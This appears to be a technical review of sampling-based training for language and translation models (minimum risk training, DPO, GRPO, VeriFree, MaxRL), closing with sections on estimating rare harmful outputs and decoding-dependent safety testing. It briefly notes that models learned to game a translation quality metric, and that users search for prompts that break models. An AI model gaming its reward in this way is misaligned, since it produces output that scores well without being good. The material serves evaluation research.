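Minimum risk training raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese-to-English test sets, but by only about 1.5 points from English to French and German. Two evaluators also compared 100 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which model produced them. They preferred the minimum risk model's version in about 54% of cases and the maximum likelihood model's in about 23%. Maximum likelihood training had peaked after about 20 hours, and minimum risk training took roughly 30 more.

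Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proved that this procedure doesn't maximise expected quality. This is partly because of the weights. With $\alpha = 0.005$, a translation 100 nats less likely than another still gets 61% of its weight. In their counterexample, with samples of two, training converges to a parameter value of about 0.295, while the best value is 0.25. Expected reward there is 0.560, only slightly below the maximum of 0.5625.

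### Whether the reward matters

Choshen and colleagues' more serious objection was that the reward might have little to do with the gains. They trained a German–English model with REINFORCE, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. Then they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for everything, and the score rose to 30.72.

With a constant reward, the expected gradient is zero, but individual updates are not. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the likelier one has a probability of 0.9, and the step size is 1. Sampling the likelier token, which happens nine times in ten, raises its probability to 0.917, while sampling the other lowers it to 0.60. The logit changes cancel on average, but a model that samples only a few times in a given context usually sees only the likelier token. The distribution then becomes more peaked whatever the reward. Choshen and colleagues suspected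 that this sharpening, rather than learning from the reward, explained much of the improvement.

They also simulated how far REINFORCE could promote a correct token. Using realistic starting probabilities over 30,715 tokens, they gave the correct token a reward of 2, the ten likeliest tokens 1 and the rest 0. After 100,000 steps, the correct token became the most likely only if it had started in second place. It barely gained even after a million steps if it had started below fourth place. In their real translation model, about half of the correct tokens not already ranked first were in fourth place or lower.

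Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that a reward can't teach much about data a model has already learned from. They compared two German–English models, one trained on the same kind of text that the rewards covered and one trained on a different kind. The figures are BLEU scores with a beam of five:

| Further training | Same kind of text | Different kind of text |
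|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient minus average reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Fine-tuning on human translations | – | 29.38 |

On unfamiliar text, a constant reward sharpened the model more than any informative reward did, but it brought no improvement. So an informative reward matters when the model still has something to learn. Among the reward-based methods, minimum risk training gained the most, despite its flawed theory, but fine-tuning on human translations gained more. The rewards were BLEU scores computed from those same translations, and such scores are more informative than most users' ratings would be.

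Sampling during training also made wide beams less harmful. On familiar text, widening the beam from 5 to 50 lowered the original model's score by 0.24 points, but lowered the score of the model with minimum risk training by only 0.05.

For some years the approach had mixed results. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports that improving on strong systems this way was hard, and that one team's BLEU gains did not show up in human ratings.

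### Better translations with a worse fit to the data

*Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wübker and colleagues, 2025) combined sampling with DPO to train a model that translates English into 30 languages. In each of five rounds, the model generated 65 translations for each of 8,000 English segments, and the metric CometKiwi scored them. The best translation of each segment became the preferred response, and a random worse one became the dispreferred response. The model was then trained on these pairs with DPO before the next round.

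Training covered only five target languages, but scores on three neural metrics rose for all 30. Professional translators marked errors in two languages left out of training. Weighted error points per segment fell from 6.3 to 5.2 for Japanese and from 6.4 to 5.0 for Lithuanian. In Latvian, which was also left out, the model became much more consistent at adapting foreign names to Latvian spelling, as the language requires. It can't have learned this from the new data, so training must have strengthened a habit it already had.

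Uhlig and colleagues then measured the change in likelihood on a separate English–German model whose training data they had. Average perplexity on a million training pairs rose from 7.2 to 9.4 while translation quality improved. The increase is roughly 0.27 nats per token, so a typical 30-token reference translation became about 3,000 times less likely. Lower likelihood was appropriate for some of those references. Uhlig and colleagues cite a manual audit that found mismatched meanings in 15% of the pairs in one web-mined collection and 32% in another. A developer using likelihood on the original data to measure progress would have concluded that training was making the model worse.

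They also applied the method to ALMA, the translation model that contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) had improved using a fixed dataset. The two methods scored similarly on neural metrics, but average BLEU fell from 29.9 to 29.0 with fresh samples and to 25.5 with CPO. So sampling kept the model closer to human wording, as in the earlier experiment with ALMA.

### Why sampling helps when it adds no information

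The success of online training is puzzling because Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and direct maximum likelihood on the comparisons give the same model under ideal conditions. All of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, so its scores on new samples can't add any.

They studied the puzzle by training models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO both offline and online. The offline model learned from human comparisons. The online model wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons picked the best and worst for it to learn from. Both runs used the same starting model, settings and number of training steps. GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries by 10 to 12 percentage points across datasets of different sizes. Even a model that had already finished offline training improved when it trained on its own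 samples.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their maze example, you can check a route by making sure it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but to find one, you need to know which way to turn at every junction. A language model's next-token probabilities have to reflect everything that could follow each token, whereas a reward model scores only the finished text. If simpler models take less data to learn, the same comparisons can yield a good reward model but only a mediocre language model. Online training then adjusts the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

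Two results support this. Reward models much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries picked the best of several about as well as larger reward models did. A reward model that scored whole summaries was also more accurate on held-out comparisons than one that summed token log-probabilities, although both had the same data and starting point.

The explanation also implies that online training should lose its advantage when judging a response is as hard as writing one. To test this, Swamy and colleagues asked for two-word summaries, and online training added at most about 1 point. They then rewarded overlap with a particular human summary, and online training added nothing. A judge can't assess that overlap without in effect knowing the human summary.

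The result on overlap is stronger evidence than the result on two-word summaries, which may also leave less room for improvement. Further offline training still raised the overlap score slightly, so the model had not reached a ceiling. The experiments cover one task and small models, and other causes may contribute. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they tested.

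### What online training costs

Online training spends most of its computation on writing and scoring responses. Uhlig and colleagues' model wrote 520,000 translations per round to produce fewer than 8,000 comparisons. The common alternative to DPO in recent work is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which uses all the samples. It scores a group of responses to one prompt and weights each by

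$$\frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is the response's reward. If one of four responses is right, it gets a weight of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four are wrong, every weight is zero, a convention that *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (2026) spells out in applying GRPO to speech translation. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has no success in 85% of groups of 16, so it usually learns nothing from that problem. If it never solves the problem, more samples won't help, and someone has to supply a solution.

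Errors in the reward do more damage online because the model keeps producing responses that exploit them. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026), which describes a growing body of work applying GRPO to translation, notes that earlier research had already found this kind of training sensitive to noisy rewards. Developers have responded by combining several rewards:

- *RIVAL* (2025) found that training was unstable with only a learned preference reward, so it added a second reward model that predicts BLEU.
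- *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a translation model trained with GRPO on a language model's separate scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness.
- *Mending the Holes* (2026) adds checks on language and word alignment to a quality metric, because models had learned to game the metric.

Training can also make a model's responses less varied. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) summarises evidence that, on tasks with checkable answers, the trained model solves more problems than the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets enough attempts.

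*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains how this can happen when prompts share a limited set of solution strategies. Suppose nine problems can be solved only with strategy 1 and a tenth only with strategy 2. A model that uses each strategy half of the time succeeds on 50% of single attempts. If training raises its use of strategy 1 to 90%, average single-attempt success rises to 82%, but success on the tenth problem falls from 50% to 10%. With 16 attempts per problem, average success drops from almost 100% to 98%. The paper proves that when strategies specialise in this way, every update that improves average single-attempt success lowers success on at least one prompt. A model that could recognise which problem needs strategy 2 would avoid the trade-off, so the result depends on how closely a real model's choice of strategy on one prompt is linked to its choice on others.

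### Scoring a reference answer after sampled reasoning

Many questions have a known answer but no program that can check a response reliably. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, combine sampling with likelihood for such questions. Their method, VeriFree, lets the model write its reasoning $z$, then appends the reference answer $y^*$ and uses that answer's likelihood as the reward. If exactly one string counts as correct, this equals the chance of a correct answer:

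$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big].$$

Likelihood is the right objective here because the answer is short and the reasoning comes from the model itself. The estimate is also less noisy than a checker's because the model doesn't have to sample an answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 33.3% to 46.9%, while training with a separate verifier model raised it to 47.0%.

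The equality fails when an answer can take several forms. Suppose the reference answer is "8/5". One line of reasoning leads to "1.6" with probability 0.90 and to "8/5" with probability 0.05. Another leads to "8/5" with probability 0.30 and otherwise to a wrong answer. The first is right 95% of the time, but VeriFree gives the second six times the reward. Zhou and colleagues report that a single reference answer was still enough for models to learn good reasoning in practice.

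Long answers cause a different problem. If each token has a probability of 0.7, a 7-token answer has a likelihood of 0.08, but a 100-token answer has a likelihood of about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, which gives the model almost nothing to learn from. *RLPR* (2025) notes that VeriFree was limited to answers shorter than 7 tokens, and uses the average per-token probability instead, which doesn't shrink with length. But this average no longer equals the chance of being right. In a 30-token answer, 29 tokens at 0.95 and a crucial "not" at 0.01 average 0.92.

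Another remedy is to take the logarithm of the probability. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that VeriFree's reward produces no learning if the reference answer's probability is almost zero at the start. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes log-probabilities as more practical for long answers. With logarithms, raising the probability from $10^{-16}$ to $10^{-14}$ increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.01 to 1.

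Zhou and colleagues argue against earlier methods of this kind, which also raise the reference answer's likelihood but with the same weight after good and bad reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, such a method still trains the model to write 6. VeriFree gives that training step little weight because the reference answer is unlikely after that reasoning. With a log-probability reward on long answers, much of any gain may again come from matching one reference's wording.

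### Raising the likelihood of success

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids dependence on wording by maximising the logarithm of the probability of *any* correct response. For a success probability $p$, this logarithm expands into

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms reward a model for solving a problem at least once in many attempts.

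The algorithm, MaxRL, differs from REINFORCE in one division. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the successful samples and divides by the number of samples, $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of successes, and skips the prompt if there are none. In expectation, this multiplies the gradient of $p$ by $\big(1 - (1-p)^N\big)/p$, which approaches the maximum likelihood weight $1/p$ as $N$ grows. More samples therefore change what MaxRL aims at, while in REINFORCE they only reduce noise. The weights on three prompts are:

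| Success rate on the prompt | REINFORCE | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | Exact maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives equal weight to prompts the model almost always solves and prompts it almost never solves. The paper conjectures that this contributes to the loss of variety.

In tests with two Qwen3 base models on four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. With many attempts, it also beat the base model in seven of eight cases, whereas GRPO often fell below it. With a perfect checker to pick out correct solutions, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate. The loss of variety therefore depends at least partly on the objective and is not inevitable when training on samples.

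MaxRL requires a yes-or-no reward, so it doesn't yet apply to open-ended requests where responses are better or worse by degrees. *RL2ML* (2026) extends MaxRL to a wider family of objectives, using the same link between the number of samples and the objective they estimate.

### Testing at the settings users get

The quality of a model's samples depends on the decoding settings, so test results apply only to the settings used. Suppose a harmful response starts with a token that has a probability of 1%, and all acceptable responses start with the same other token. At a temperature of 1, one response in 100 starts with the harmful token. At 0.5, about one in 9,800 does. Greedy decoding or nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 never produces it. A developer who tests with greedy decoding would therefore miss the harmful response, but anyone who can raise the temperature would soon see it.

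This matters a great deal for unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, because a sampled answer may still reveal the knowledge even when the most likely answer no longer does. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes evaluating the whole output distribution, with bounds that hold with high probability.

A simple bound of this kind covers the case where a test finds nothing wrong. If a fault has probability $f$, then $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which is about $3/n$:

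| Samples, none faulty | Upper limit on the fault rate | Chance of missing a fault with probability 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |

A test of 1,000 samples will miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 responses 99% of the time, but that fault should appear about 100 times in 10 million responses. Finding no faults in the test doesn't even rule out 30,000 faults in those 10 million. These figures assume that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the judge notices every fault.

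### Faults too rare to sample

Likelihood is useful for rare outputs because a model can score text that it would almost never write. For example, the likelihood of a particular password after a given prompt is the exact chance that the model's response starts with that password, provided the calculation uses the same decoding settings as generation. A single pass through the model can measure a probability of one in a billion, while estimating it by sampling would take billions of responses. However, most harmful behaviours can take many forms, so the likelihood of one harmful response is only a lower limit on the chance of the behaviour.

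An average fault rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread over prompts. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every prompt carries that risk, or that one prompt in 100,000 always triggers the fault. Sampling more responses to the same 1,000 test prompts would reveal the first kind of fault but probably not the second.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this by estimating each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the prompt produces a given behaviour, and extrapolating from the highest values. The method covers broader kinds of behaviour than earlier work by Wu and Hilton, which forecast only how often greedy decoding would produce a specific token. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 100 million among 100 prompts and 1 in 10 million among 1,000. If it keeps growing tenfold with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst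 of 10 million prompts will trigger the behaviour about once in 1,000 responses.

Such a forecast can warn of a behaviour that no test sample has shown. But it assumes that the trend continues far beyond the tested range and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The second assumption fails when people search for prompts that break a model.
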